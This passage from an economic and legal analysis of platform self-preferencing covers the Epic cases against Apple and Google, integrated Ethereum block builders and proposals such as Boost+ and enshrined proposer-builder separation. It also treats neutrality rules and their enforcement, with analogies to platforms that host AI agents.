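Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court in April 2025. She banned it from charging any fee on purchases outside an app and referred the company and one of its executives to prosecutors for a possible criminal case. Internal documents that Apple had at first withheld were an important part of her evidence. They showed that Apple expected few developers to pay its 27% fee. Without them, the fee might have looked like a clumsy attempt to price the use of Apple's technology.

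### What Apple may charge now

In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding against Apple, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, who later wrote the ruling on Perplexity's Comet. The order Apple had violated did not mention fees, but Smith held that a fee high enough to keep developers from using links amounted to a ban on links. The European Commission made the same objection to Meta's charge for AI assistants on WhatsApp.

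The appeals court reversed the permanent ban on fees because the ban punished Apple without giving it a way to comply. The court suggested a fee covering the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to handle links, plus some payment for the technology that links directly use. Apple may stop developers from making their links more prominent than its own payment option, but it must allow equal prominence.

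Under that ruling, Apple cannot charge for linked purchases until the district court approves a fee. In August 2026, Apple proposed a 15% fee, or 5% for small businesses (Mendes, 2026, *Apple proposes commissions of up to 15% for off-App Store purchases*). A fee based only on the direct cost of links would be zero, according to coverage collected by Tsai (2026) in *Apple Proposes 15% External Purchase Fee*, but Apple argues that this would ignore the value of its platform.

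The proposal is far less restrictive than the 27% fee. With payment costs of 3.5%, a developer who pays the 30% commission could lose about 14% of buyers before a link stopped being worthwhile. A small business, which pays 15% inside the app, could lose only about 7%. Small developers may also pay more to process payments, which would lower that figure further.

The Supreme Court has agreed to hear Apple's challenge to the contempt finding, with argument set for 11 January 2027, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). Apple says it should not be punished for violating the "spirit" of an order, according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. This is a serious argument, since a company should be able to tell from an order what it may not do, but accepting it would require judges to foresee every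 substitute for the conduct they ban. A victory might not clear Apple completely, because the Ninth Circuit found that two of the design rules violated the order's wording, including one that allowed only "buttons" with no visible outline.

### Rival stores inside Google Play

Epic did better against Google. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally monopolized Android app distribution and in-app payments. Google had discouraged phone manufacturers from promoting or preinstalling other app stores. Google received a stricter order than Apple even though Android was more open than the iPhone. This is partly because American courts are more willing to condemn deals that keep rivals out than a company's refusal to open its own system, which gives platform owners a legal reason to keep their systems closed from the start.

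In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and give them access to its catalogue of apps. Any new store needs apps before users will install it, but developers have little reason to supply apps to a store without users. Sharing the catalogue addresses this problem.

Google and Epic tried to replace these terms with a settlement. Under the version they announced in March 2026, Google would lower its fees, but users would still have to go through the more cumbersome process of downloading rival stores from outside Google Play (Brome, 2026, *Google Relents on Third-Party App Stores in the US*). Nancy Rose, an MIT economist, advised the court that the settlement was unlikely to let rivals overcome their disadvantage quickly (Tsai, 2026, *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*). The two companies had also agreed to an $800 million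 partnership, and a deal that satisfied Epic would not necessarily have helped other stores. They withdrew the settlement in July.

Under terms that have applied in the United States since 22 July, Google Play carries rival app stores and lets them list its apps unless a developer opts out, but Google can require them to block malware and respect intellectual property (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*). The technology writer John Gruber expects most large developers to opt out, though perhaps not game developers. If he is right, rival stores will lack many of the apps people want most.

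Outside the United States, Google is continuing a separate programme for registered stores. In June, it also began introducing other payment methods and new service fees in major markets, according to iClarified's *Google Opens Play Store to Alternative Payments Under Epic Settlement* (2026).

Google and Epic were soon back before Donato, disputing whether Google had to show rival stores in its search results or could "relegate" them to a separate page (Law360's *Epic Says Google Wants To Hide Rival App Stores In Search*). On 13 August, Donato found "anti-competitive friction" in the process of reaching a rival store (Law360's *'Anticompetitive Friction'*). He gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens, according to Stanciuc's *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (2026).

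Donato acted about three weeks after the terms took effect, whereas Apple's plan for links had been in place for more than 15 months when Gonzalez Rogers acted. Her case was harder, since she had to obtain and review thousands of internal documents. But Donato had also asked for monthly reports during the three-year order, according to Law360's *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*, so he could deal with obstacles as they appeared.

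### United States v. Apple

The US Justice Department and a group of states brought a broader case against Apple in March 2024. They allege that Apple protects a smartphone monopoly by using its app rules and its control of iPhone functions against products that would make switching phones easier. Their examples include cloud gaming services, digital wallets and "super apps", which run many small programs inside one app. An AI assistant that hosts other companies' apps closely resembles a super app, so the outcome may affect how freely such assistants can operate on an iPhone.

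Apple argues that it is free to choose how it designs its products and whom it deals with. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case, and it moved on to evidence gathering. He ruled that the allegations could support a claim if proved, but did not decide whether Apple had broken the law.

### What happens when the owner releases a competing app

A platform owner's entry can help other developers. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018), Jens Foerderer and colleagues studied the launch of Google Photos in 2015. They followed 6,620 Android apps and compared photography apps with similar apps that the launch did not affect. The difference between the two groups after the launch shows its effect if both would otherwise have changed in the same way.

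The launch made a major update to a photography app 9.6% more likely. Foerderer and colleagues attribute this mainly to greater public interest in photography apps, which gave developers more reason to improve them. The effect was strongest for larger developers and those with a wider range of apps. An update is a sign of effort, but it does not show that the developer earned more or that the improvement was worthwhile.

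Wen Wen and Feng Zhu's 2019 study of Android developers who faced the threat of Google's entry had a less favourable result. Those developers put less work into the affected apps and raised their prices, though some moved their effort to other products. The two findings are compatible, since a new app from the platform owner can draw attention to a whole category while discouraging the developers of the most similar apps. Neither study shows what would happen if the owner also denied those developers a function that its own app used.

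### Security and payment for investment

Apple says its control protects people from fraud and malicious apps. Gonzalez Rogers gave this argument some weight in 2021, when she left the compulsory payment system in place and recognised that Apple's closed system benefited competition. She rejected it as a justification for the limits on links. Apple reviewed every link before approving it, and a link was no more dangerous on the purchase page than elsewhere in the app. Apps selling physical goods could send people to outside payment systems without showing a warning.

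Donato's order against Google likewise lets the company screen rival stores for malware. The American courts have thus accepted security as a reason for checks that address a specific danger, but not for obstacles that developers face only when they compete for the payment.

The argument that commissions encourage investment is harder to dismiss. Apple charges developers $99 a year, which it says is not meant to pay for its tools. It relies instead on a percentage of sales, which gives it a reason to build things that help developers sell more. A commission also lets new developers pay little until their apps succeed. But the developers of many successful apps pay almost nothing beyond the $99, because they earn money from advertising or sell physical goods. The commission applies to digital sales, including subscriptions that compete with Apple's own.

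Apple has also pointed out that other stores charge about 30%. The Ninth Circuit accepted in 2023 that the advertised rates were similar, but noted that other stores often negotiate lower ones. Amazon, for example, advertised a 30% rate, but developers paid about 18% on average. Epic's own store charged 12%. Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had never tied its rate to the value of its technology, which made it hard for Apple to justify charging nearly the same rate on sales it did not process. The appeals court still allowed some payment for that technology, so the remaining dispute is mainly about the amount.

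### The same powers over AI agents

Many AI assistants are apps in these stores. If a user buys a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT inside its iPhone app, a 30% commission comes to $6.

Of the app stores' controls over access, fees and review, review has the clearest equivalents on platforms that host AI agents. These are the directories from which assistants draw outside apps and Google's certificates for rival assistants on Android. Fees also appear on these platforms, though Meta and the model providers have charged by use instead of taking a share of revenue.

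Limits on steering have not been central to the disputes over WhatsApp, Comet or Android. They could become more effective with agents, because an assistant can write the whole answer the user sees. A hotel's app inside ChatGPT might advertise a lower price on the hotel's website, but the user would see that offer only if ChatGPT included it in the answer.

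## Ethereum block builders that also trade

Ethereum is a public network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and trades in digital currencies. Some of the companies that decide the order of those trades also trade on the network, competing with the outside programs whose trades they handle. Apple has a similar conflict of interest in its App Store, but anyone can read Ethereum's finished record, and researchers have used it to estimate what these companies earn.

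### How a block is made

Every 12 seconds, Ethereum adds a batch of transactions, called a block, to its record. Computers called validators maintain the record, and each has 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, on deposit as security. For each block, the network randomly picks one validator as the proposer, which may decide what waiting transactions to include and in what order.

The order of transactions is worth money because each trade changes the price for the next one. Suppose a pool of currency on Ethereum sells ether for $2,000, and the price on Binance, an exchange run by a company, has just risen to $2,010. The first trader to reach the pool can buy there and sell on Binance for almost $10 more per coin. That purchase raises the pool's price, leaving little profit for the second trader. In a sandwich attack, a trader buys just before someone else's large purchase pushes the price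 up, then sells just after it. Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the total profit available from including, leaving out and reordering transactions.

Searchers are automated traders that look for these opportunities and send their transactions to builders, with a payment for a good position. A builder arranges transactions into a complete block and bids to have it used, and the proposer normally takes the highest bid. *Structural Advantages for Integrated Builders in MEV-Boost* (Pai and Resnick, 2023) compares the proposer to a random New Yorker who may order every trade on the New York Stock Exchange for 12 seconds. The New Yorker wouldn't know how to profit from this and would do best to auction the right to trading firms.

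About 90% of proposers do the same through MEV-Boost, auction software in use since September 2022. A proposer who saw a block before signing it could steal the trades in it, and a builder could fail to pay for a block the proposer signed without seeing. An intermediary called a relay therefore holds the block and shows the proposer only a summary and the bid. The relay publishes the whole block once the proposer has signed.

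In this market the builder is the host platform, and the searchers are the programs it hosts. Some builders belong to firms that also run a searcher. These integrated builders order the trades, decide which to admit and see rivals' trades before they happen, so they have all three levers of self-preferencing.

### The advantage of bidding last

By 2023, builders run by trading firms were overtaking many neutral builders. Faster communication between trader and builder was an obvious reason. Pai and Resnick showed that integration also lets a trader decide later, with more information, how much to pay.

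Suppose a trade between the pool and Binance will turn out to be worth either 1.5 or 0.5 ETH, with equal chances, depending on how the Binance price moves over the next few seconds. If everyone had to bid before the price moved, competition would push the bids to about the average value of 1.0 ETH, and the proposer would receive that amount.

Suppose outside searchers still have to bid early, while the integrated builder can wait until the price has moved. An outsider bids 0.9. If the trade turns out to be worth 1.5, the integrated builder bids slightly more than 0.9 and takes it. If it turns out to be worth 0.5, the integrated builder stays out, and the outsider pays 0.9 for a trade worth 0.5. The outsider wins only when the trade is worth less than its bid, which economists call the winner's curse. To avoid losing money, it can bid at most 0.5.

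The proposer then receives about 0.5 whichever way the price moves, half of what it would have earned if everyone had bid at the same time. The integrated builder follows every rule of the auction and gains 1.0 when the price moves in its favor, or 0.5 on average. In Pai and Resnick's version, the value can fall almost to zero, so the outsiders bid nothing and the integrated builder always wins.

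Real auctions are less one-sided, because proposers don't stop them at an exact moment and the integrated builder may miss its chance to bid last. Let *p* be the probability that it gets that chance, and let *b* be the outsider's bid. With at least two outsiders competing, the winning one bids until its average profit is zero:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) + *p* × ½ × (0.5 − *b*) = 0.

The first term is its gain when nobody can respond, and the second is its loss when the integrated builder leaves it with a bad trade. Solving for *b* gives

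*b* = (1 − 0.75*p*) / (1 − 0.5*p*).

If the integrated builder moves last half the time, the outsider can bid 0.83, but only 0.59 if the builder moves last nine times in ten.

Shorter gaps between blocks would help by giving prices less time to move. If the trade could only turn out to be worth 1.2 or 0.8, the outsider could safely bid 0.8 even against a builder that always bid last. The proposer would then lose a fifth of its income instead of half, though the integrated builder would still win whenever the trade was worth 1.2.

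Pai and Resnick describe a second advantage, which exists even when nobody learns anything about prices. An independent searcher has to set its bid before it knows what its competitors will bid. Suppose it has found a trade worth 0.8 ETH and faces one integrated builder, whose own trade is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 1 ETH. The searcher's best bid is 0.4 ETH, which wins 40% of the time and earns 0.4 ETH when it wins, for an expected profit of 0.16 ETH. If the searcher owned a builder, it could raise its bid during the auction and pay just enough to win. It would then win 80% of the time and still earn an average of 0.4 ETH per win, doubling its expected profit to 0.32 ETH. Against three integrated builders, an independent searcher would earn about 42% of what it could earn by integrating.

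Earlier work by Pai and Resnick with Tivas Gupta supports the timing explanation. They found that integrated builders won far more blocks when the price on ordinary exchanges had been volatile since the last block, which is when late information is worth most. But this advantage may not be what drives other builders out of the market. *From Competition to Centralization* (Wu, Thiery and colleagues, 2024) simulated auctions among ten builders, using data from July to September 2024 to set the size and frequency of trades. Unequal access to private trades concentrated the market, while a moderate speed advantage reduced proposers' income but had little effect on concentration. Builders with better access to private trades also bid a smaller share of their blocks' value.

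### Who wins the auctions

Three builders, beaverbuild, rsync and Titan, made about 80% of the blocks sold through MEV-Boost between October 2023 and March 2024. In *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024), Öz, Sui and colleagues examined all 1.19 million blocks from that period and labelled their 174 million transactions by type. Builders that received many different kinds of transactions won more blocks, and profits were higher for builders that received transactions no other builder had. A newcomer needs these exclusive transactions to make money, but searchers and trading apps tend to give them only to builders that already win often.

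These are correlations, and a successful builder would attract more trades even if those trades had not caused its success. Stronger evidence comes from the losing bids, which are missing from the public record. Yang, Nayak and Zhang (2024), in *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market*, collected about 12 billion bids from September 2022 to October 2024. For 301,479 auctions in 2023, they also obtained the contents of the losing blocks, so they could work out what each block was worth to its builder.

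In 91.8% of those auctions, the winner bid at least as much as the second-best block was worth, so competition was working. But the second-best block was often worth much less than the best. That gap cost proposers between 5.6% and 11.5% in the weeks studied, while weak competition cost them at most 1.7%. For 2024, Yang and colleagues could calculate only a minimum loss, from the winning blocks. The median daily minimum rose to 21.2%, from 4.1% before.

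Private order flow, the transactions that searchers and trading apps send straight to builders instead of to the public waiting list, explains much of the gap. By October 2024 it supplied more than 80% of the value in over half of all blocks. The largest estimated loss to a proposer that month came from block 21,000,813. Titan received transactions worth 55.5 ETH from Banana Gun, a bot that trades for users of the messaging app Telegram. Titan won the block with a bid of 2.8 ETH, while the next-highest bid was 0.028 ETH. That left 52.7 ETH for Titan and Banana Gun to share. If Banana Gun had sent the same transactions to a second capable builder, the two builders would probably have bid against each other until most of that money went to the proposer.

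Yang and colleagues attributed 32.6% of proposers' estimated losses in 2024 to transactions that Banana Gun sent only to Titan, a separate company. They attributed 5.7% to beaverbuild's exclusive trades from its integrated searcher, SCP, and 1.9% to rsync's from its own searcher, Wintermute. They had to infer which trades were exclusive from how low the other builders bid. When tested on four builder-searcher pairs already known to be integrated, the method identified the right builder at least 96% of the time. Exclusive contracts thus cost proposers much more that year than common ownership did, and a rule against builders owning searchers would not have affected the largest contract, between Titan and Banana Gun.

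Exclusivity also wastes block space. Suppose beaverbuild has a trade worth 3 ETH and Titan has one worth 5 ETH, and the two don't conflict. A block with both would be worth 8 ETH, but neither builder has both trades, so the winning block is worth 5 ETH. The omitted trade may be worthless by the next block, 12 seconds later.

By April 2025 beaverbuild and Titan were winning more than 90% of auctions. Having so few builders also makes it easier to keep particular users' transactions out of blocks. Builders that refused some transactions made over half of all blocks until beaverbuild stopped refusing them in July 2024.

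### Earning from blocks or from trades

*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) estimates the profits from trades between Ethereum's pools and ordinary exchanges. It identifies 7.2 million such trades by 19 searchers between August 2023 and March 2025. Only the half of each trade that takes place on Ethereum is public. The paper values the other half at Binance prices from the moment when each searcher's trades typically looked most profitable. This method probably overstates the profits because it ignores how a searcher's own selling affects the price.

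By this estimate the 19 searchers took in $233.8 million, before paying builders. Wintermute, SCP and a searcher the researchers nicknamed Kayle accounted for 73% of it over the whole period and around 90% by early 2025. The profits of the three leading builders had quite different sources:

| Builder | Its own searcher | Blocks built | Profit from building | Searcher's profit in those blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
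| beaverbuild | SCP | 1.60 million | $66.7 million | $11.1 million |
| rsync | Wintermute | 0.54 million | $9.7 million | $14.8 million |
| Titan | None | 1.21 million | $92.4 million | None |

Beaverbuild earned about six times as much from building blocks as SCP earned from trading in them. The firm behind rsync earned more from trading than from building, and seems to have used its builder mainly to get its most profitable trades into blocks. Titan made the most without owning a searcher, though it may have passed some of its profit back to partners such as Banana Gun in payments that don't appear on Ethereum.

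SCP and Wintermute paid nearly 90% of their trading revenue to their own builders. For SCP, this moved money within one business, as it did for Google's shopping service when it bid against rivals for space on Google's own page. An independent searcher that offered 90% would give up almost all of its revenue. Independent searchers that spread their trades among builders typically kept 30% to 70%, but their share of the market shrank.

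Kayle's rise suggests that a contract between a trader and a builder can have much the same effect as ownership. From June 2024 Kayle sent its best trades to Titan, and over the next four months Titan's share of blocks rose and fell with the share of trading volume that Kayle placed in Titan's blocks. Each side's growth on one day also predicted the other's on the next. This fits a partnership in which each strengthens the other, although another cause, such as Titan improving its software, could have helped both. Rsync's share fell below 5% by September. Wintermute then kept more of its trading revenue, perhaps because it had stopped subsidising its builder.

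These figures don't show that beaverbuild puts SCP's trades ahead of rivals' trades that would pay more. Rejecting a better offer would make its block less valuable and more likely to lose the auction, which gives it a reason not to do so. This incentive is weaker when its block is worth far more than any competing block.

### Leaked and copied trades

A searcher has to show the builder its whole transaction, which is often enough to copy it. If a searcher finds a trade worth 2.5 ETH and offers the builder 2.0 to include it, a builder that also trades could drop that transaction, insert an identical one of its own and keep all 2.5. It could also tell a searcher it favors what a competitor was doing, or place its own trades before and after the searcher's.

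Copying would earn the builder 0.5 ETH in this case but might drive the searcher away. If the searcher would have paid the builder 100 ETH over the coming months, copying makes sense only when the chance of losing that business is below 0.5%. A builder therefore has good reason to behave honestly towards a large, watchful searcher and less reason with a small one.

Searchers and trading apps take this danger seriously. Yang and colleagues found that they rely on informal reputation and often refuse to deal with unknown builders. MEV Blocker, a service that protects users' trades from sandwich attacks, requires a builder to have won at least 1% of blocks in each week of the previous month. By October 2024, a newcomer without private trades would have had to spend at least 18 ETH on unprofitable bids to qualify. Such rules protect searchers, but they also shield established builders, including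 the integrated ones, from new competitors.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that providers in the same line of business tend not to give exclusive trades to the same builder at the same time. They suggest that each provider fears the builder would pass its trades to the other. This is plausible, but a builder with one exclusive partner may simply have less to offer a second.

None of this proves that builders have leaked or copied trades, and Yang and colleagues don't name any builder that has. Proposers committed the thefts that Öz and colleagues mention, exploiting faults in relays to unpack blocks and take searchers' trades. Some of SCP's competitors use its builder, beaverbuild. Kayle sent it 45% of its trading volume, and a searcher nicknamed Thresh sent 60%. They may have trusted beaverbuild, but it also built so many blocks that they would have missed many trades by avoiding it.

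Public records are of limited help here. A searcher can see that its trade is missing and that a similar one took its place, but two searchers often find the same opportunity independently, and a dishonest builder could trade from a new address. Even with access to the losing blocks, Yang and colleagues couldn't tell whether a builder had never received a transaction or had received it and left it out.

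### What separation left out

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed separating proposers from builders to stop large, expert validators from earning more than small ones and gradually taking over. The separation has worked in that a small validator can now sell its block through the same auction as a large one without knowing anything about trading. But Yang and colleagues warn that heavy losses in the auction could tempt sophisticated proposers to build their own blocks again.

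The design did not separate builders from searchers. According to Pai and Resnick, its early advocates seem to have imagined neutral builders, and the first few were neutral. But builders were not required to stay neutral, and a trading firm with its own builder could outbid those that did. Separating builders from validators had moved the validators' conflict of interest to a much smaller group of companies.

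Some services tried to restore equal access. MEV Blocker and a similar service, MEV-Share, send users' transactions to every builder that meets their conditions, so builders compete for them and more of the value goes to proposers. But using these services is optional, and Maestro, another Telegram trading bot, stopped sending transactions to either in November 2023 and later sent some only to beaverbuild. The most valuable trades are the hardest for such services to keep, because an exclusive deal is worth most for those trades.

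### Sealed hardware and Boost+

A trusted execution environment is a sealed section of a computer chip. The computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside, and the chip can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A builder that worked entirely inside one could arrange searchers' trades without anyone at the company seeing them. BuilderNet already builds blocks this way. But it competes within MEV-Boost, which has no rules for dealings between searchers and builders, so a searcher can still take its best trades to Titan.

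Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boost+*, propose that searchers send their transactions to the sealed hardware and that builders submit only a program for arranging them. After a fixed deadline, the hardware would run every program on the same transactions and choose the block that paid the most. Each program would run in isolation, unable to communicate with its owner, so a builder that wanted to jump ahead of a rival's trade would have to guess that trade in advance.

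The payments are meant to make honesty the most profitable strategy. A searcher pays for the harm that including its trade does to others. If two searchers bid 10 and 7 for an opportunity only one can have, the higher bidder wins and gets 3 back, so it pays 7. Bidding less than 10 could lose it the trade but would never lower the price. A searcher whose trade conflicts with no one else's gets its whole bid back. If a builder's program produces the winning block, the builder receives the difference in value between that block and the next-best one, and the proposer keeps the rest.

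These refunds remove much of the reason for exclusive deals. Banana Gun's transactions seldom conflict with anyone else's, so under Boost+ it could keep the value it now has to share with Titan. The proposer would be no better off, because a refunded bid earns it nothing, and proposers' losses were a large part of the complaint against exclusive deals. Proposers choose whether to use Boost+, so it may have trouble attracting them. The main proofs assume the proposer has already chosen it.

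The guarantees have other limits. Zhang and colleagues supply a standard block-building program that is always available. Honest bidding is guaranteed to be a searcher's best strategy only if this program beats all the builders' programs or the searcher's trade conflicts with no other. In tests on historical data, the standard program produced the best block 53.2% of the time. In the remaining cases, a searcher whose trade conflicted with another's might have gained by misstating the trade's value. The proofs also assume that nobody breaks into the hardware or infers secrets from its behaviour.

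Boost+ would reduce the timing advantage without ending it. Everyone would face the same deadline, and a builder's program could not check the Binance price while running. But a trading firm with a faster connection to Binance could still send its trades just before the deadline, using a newer price than its competitors had.

### Separation written into the protocol

Ethereum's developers are now building the separation of proposers and builders into the network's rules. *EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design, which developers call enshrined proposer-builder separation. Its main purpose is to remove the need to trust a relay.

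Under the new rules, a builder deposits money with the network before it bids. At the start of each 12-second slot, the proposer publishes the builder's signed promise to supply a particular block and pay the proposer a particular price for it. The builder has until halfway through the slot to reveal the block, and a committee of 512 validators reports whether it arrived in time. If enough validators saw the promise on time, the network pays the proposer from the builder's deposit even if the block never appears. The proposer can't steal the builder's trades because it commits to the block before it sees them.

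These rules protect proposers and builders from each other, but a searcher still has to show its trade to the builder. The proposal doesn't stop builders from trading or signing exclusive contracts. On its forum thread, also titled *EIP-7732*, a participant asked whether the proposal would just move the existing market structure into the protocol. The reply was that the proposal was meant to remove a forced trusted party from a network that otherwise needs none. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that none of the designs they reviewed changes the incentive to integrate.

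The new rules could make integration more troublesome. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (2025) examines the seconds between a builder's promise and the deadline for revealing the block. Suppose a builder uses its block to buy 1,000 ETH from a pool at $2,000 each, planning to sell it on Binance for $2,010. Before the deadline, the Binance price drops to $1,980. The builder would now lose $20,000 on that purchase if it revealed the block, and it owes the proposer its bid either way. If the other transactions in the block pay it less than $20,000, it does better to withhold the block. Other users' transactions then have to wait for a later block.

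A builder with no trades of its own would usually reveal the block, because it collects the other payments however the Binance price moves. Most of the leading searchers in this kind of trade are integrated with a major builder, so the builders with a motive to withhold blocks are among the largest. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention penalties as a possible remedy.

Small builders might also be unable to afford to take part. The minimum deposit is only 1 ETH, but the balance also has to cover the bid, so matching Titan's 2.8 ETH would take at least 3.8 ETH. Sigma Prime, which develops Ethereum software, objects in a post that this makes it harder for newcomers to enter an already concentrated market. Builders may also offer payment outside the deposit to proposers that trust them, which helps well-known builders more than new ones. Even a supporter of the change concedes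 in *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem* that it can't entirely remove the incentive to keep using outside relays.

Models of the new market give little reason to expect more competition among builders. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) compares it with ordinary proof-of-stake, the system of deposits by which Ethereum chooses its validators. In the simulations, income spread more evenly among proposers, while builders captured an overwhelming share of MEV. Because the comparison is not with MEV-Boost, the results don't show whether builders would be more dominant than they already are.

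*From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a new timing problem that arises because builders will be able to bid directly to the proposer, who can show an early bid to other builders to make them bid more. Builders that expect this will hide how much a block is worth to them, which can leave the proposer with less. A proposer that could credibly promise to keep early bids secret would earn more, but large, established proposers may find that promise easier to make. In test cases, running the auction in sealed hardware raised proposers' average income by about 25% compared with an ordinary auction in which the winner pays its own bid.

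The change is part of the Glamsterdam upgrade. In April 2026 the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) described it as trickier to implement than developers had expected. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026), the upgrade started on Sepolia, a test network, on 6 October as scheduled. The Foundation then postponed the next test, on the Hoodi network. Developers have since set that test for 15 December but have not chosen a date for Ethereum itself (EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026)).

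### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The timing problem could easily arise with AI agents. Suppose a phone's operating system asked several AI travel agents to quote for each trip and let its own agent quote last, after seeing the other offers. The host's agent could undercut its rivals on profitable trips and leave them the ones likely to lose money. Charging every agent the same fee would not remove this advantage, which comes from seeing the other offers first. All the agents would need the same deadline and the same information.

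Titan's success also shows that a host can profit as much from favouring a partner as from favouring a subsidiary. The Autorité de la concurrence raised the same possibility for AI agents. If Google were barred from owning an assistant, for example, it could still sell one developer exclusive use of an Android function.

Block builders differ most from hosts of AI agents in how easily outcomes can be compared. The best block for a proposer is the one that pays the most ether, whichever searcher the ether comes from, so researchers can measure how much a proposer loses from a worse block. Two AI agents asked to find a hotel may return different hotels, and people can reasonably disagree about which is better. A host can therefore always say that its own agent did the job better.

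AI agents also leave much less public evidence. Ethereum publishes every finished block, while the requests that an assistant sends to other companies' tools are private. Even with those blocks, researchers could not see rebates paid elsewhere or trades that builders had ignored. An auditor of AI agents would face the same gaps and would also need the host's permission, or a legal order, to see the rest.

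Searchers can also leave a builder more easily than most users of AI agents can leave a platform. They can send the same trade to several builders at once, and a new auction begins every 12 seconds. By contrast, someone who dislikes how a phone maker treats rival assistants may have to buy a different phone.

Sealed hardware might partly carry over to AI assistants. An assistant's maker could use it to prove that the assistant chose among rival tools with a published program, and that nobody passed one developer's data to another. But someone would first have to decide what counts as the best tool, whereas the program in Boost+ only has to find the block that pays most.

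## Neutrality rules and how to enforce them

A neutrality rule lets a company compete on its own platform but requires it to treat rivals' products as it treats its own. Examples include the European Commission's Android decision and the DMA's ban on self-preferencing in search rankings. Such rules are easiest to apply when rival products are interchangeable. AI agents rarely are, so a host that treats them equally may still send one of them most of the work.

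### Two booking agents

Suppose a phone's operating system sends each travel request to one of two booking agents, its own or a rival's. On simple trips, the host's agent completes 90% of bookings and the rival's 80%. On trips with two airlines, the host's agent completes 60% and the rival's 75%. Users ask for 1,000 trips of each kind in a month.

A host that cared only about successful bookings would keep the simple trips and send the rest to the rival, for a total of 1,650 bookings. Splitting each kind of trip evenly would produce only 1,525, so equal shares would be a poor definition of equal treatment.

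Suppose the host diverts 400 of the two-airline trips to its own agent, and 60 more bookings fail as a result. An outsider would miss this with an outcome test, which compares the agents' success rates on the requests they get. The test assumes that a host favouring its own agent gives it work the rival would do better, which should lower the favoured agent's success rate. But here the host's agent completes 1,140 of its 1,400 trips, or 81%, while the rival completes 75%, because the host's agent also gets all the easy trips. Comparing success rates for each kind of trip would expose the diversion, but the outsider would have to know which kinds to separate.

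Another simple test is to compare agents with the same visible features, such as price and user ratings, and see whether the host's own agent ranks higher. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay applied this test to Amazon's brands. The test can wrongly flag a host whose agent is better in ways the data don't include, and it can miss self-preferencing by a host that ranks by a feature only its own agent has, such as coming preinstalled.

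### Haupt's counterfactual definition

A definition from Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, is meant to avoid these errors. It asks whether the platform would rank a product the same if it did not own it. The platform first predicts, for each product and each position, the chance of a good outcome such as a click or a purchase. Ownership may then affect the ranking only through that prediction. If *R* is the ranking, *Y′* the predicted outcomes and *C* the competing offers, the rule is

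P(*R* | *Y′*, *C*, own product) = P(*R* | *Y′*, *C*, rival product).

For a two-airline trip, the predictions are 60% for the host's agent and 75% for the rival's. If the host would pass over an outside agent with a 60% prediction, it has to pass over its own. The host may still consider ownership where it matters to users. If travellers complete more bookings with the host's agent because they trust its name, the prediction can include that.

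Past data alone can't predict an offer's success, because the platform decided which offers got the best positions. In Haupt's example, 12% of people click on the platform's own offers in a prominent position, and 10% click on similar offers from others. The gap might reflect favouritism or a difference in quality. To find out, the platform would assign the position at random among offers with the same predicted success. If the gap disappears, the prediction accounts for the difference. An auditor also has to check that the platform's actual rankings follow its predictions.

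The definition can mislead when the platform has caused the difference in success. If a rival's agent fails because the host stops it whenever the user locks the phone, a ranking based on accurate predictions will put that agent second. A ranking rule therefore needs an accompanying rule on access. The host could also choose the measure of success that suits its own agent. Counting completed bookings may rank agents differently from counting bookings that travellers don't later cancel, and Haupt would accept either measure.

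### When equal access backfires

A neutrality rule can remove a real disadvantage and still leave users worse off. Online advertising in France may be an example. A website manages its advertising space with a program called an ad server and auctions the space through an exchange. Google owns the leading ad server and a large exchange. In June 2021 the Autorité de la concurrence fined it €220 million for using each to favour the other. Google's commitments included giving rival exchanges the same auction data as its own exchange by the end of June 2022. Without that data, rivals often couldn't tell why they had lost an auction.

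Decarolis and Li, in *Gatekeepers and Self-Preferencing*, studied what happened next. They took the 50 most popular websites in each of 26 countries, left out those of the largest technology companies, and collected advertising figures from January 2022 to January 2023. If the promise had restored competition, French sites should have gained advertisers and revenue. They lost both, and lost more than sites elsewhere:

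| Average per website | France, before | France, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | 626 | 311 | 414 | 321 |
| Revenue (thousands of dollars) | 270 | 116 | 455 | 406 |

To estimate what would have happened without the promise, Decarolis and Li built a "synthetic" France, a weighted mix of other countries whose figures had followed a similar path before the deadline. The real French figures fell well below it. They also used a regression to compare the change in France with the change elsewhere, and estimated an extra loss of 223 advertisers and $114,000 in revenue per site. The loss of advertisers is statistically significant in every version of the regression. In this sample, the loss of revenue is significant only in the version that adjusts for lasting differences between individual sites. A separate sample of news sites also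 shows losses, but smaller ones.

These results are only suggestive. Only one country changed its rules, so anything else that disrupted French advertising that summer would look like an effect of the promise. The figures come from the marketing-data company Semrush, not the websites' own accounts. Google also made several promises at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of sharing data.

Decarolis and Li suggest that the remedy failed because it helped only one side of the market. Websites choose the exchange, but the choice also affects advertisers, most of whom buy space with Google's tools. In 2017 Google had launched Project Poirot, which lowered the bids that its main tool for large advertisers sent to rival exchanges. Because Google had switched it on by default, it applied to more than 99% of campaigns. Better data made rival exchanges more attractive to websites but not to advertisers.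 Google also earned less from each website, so it had less reason to offer websites good terms.

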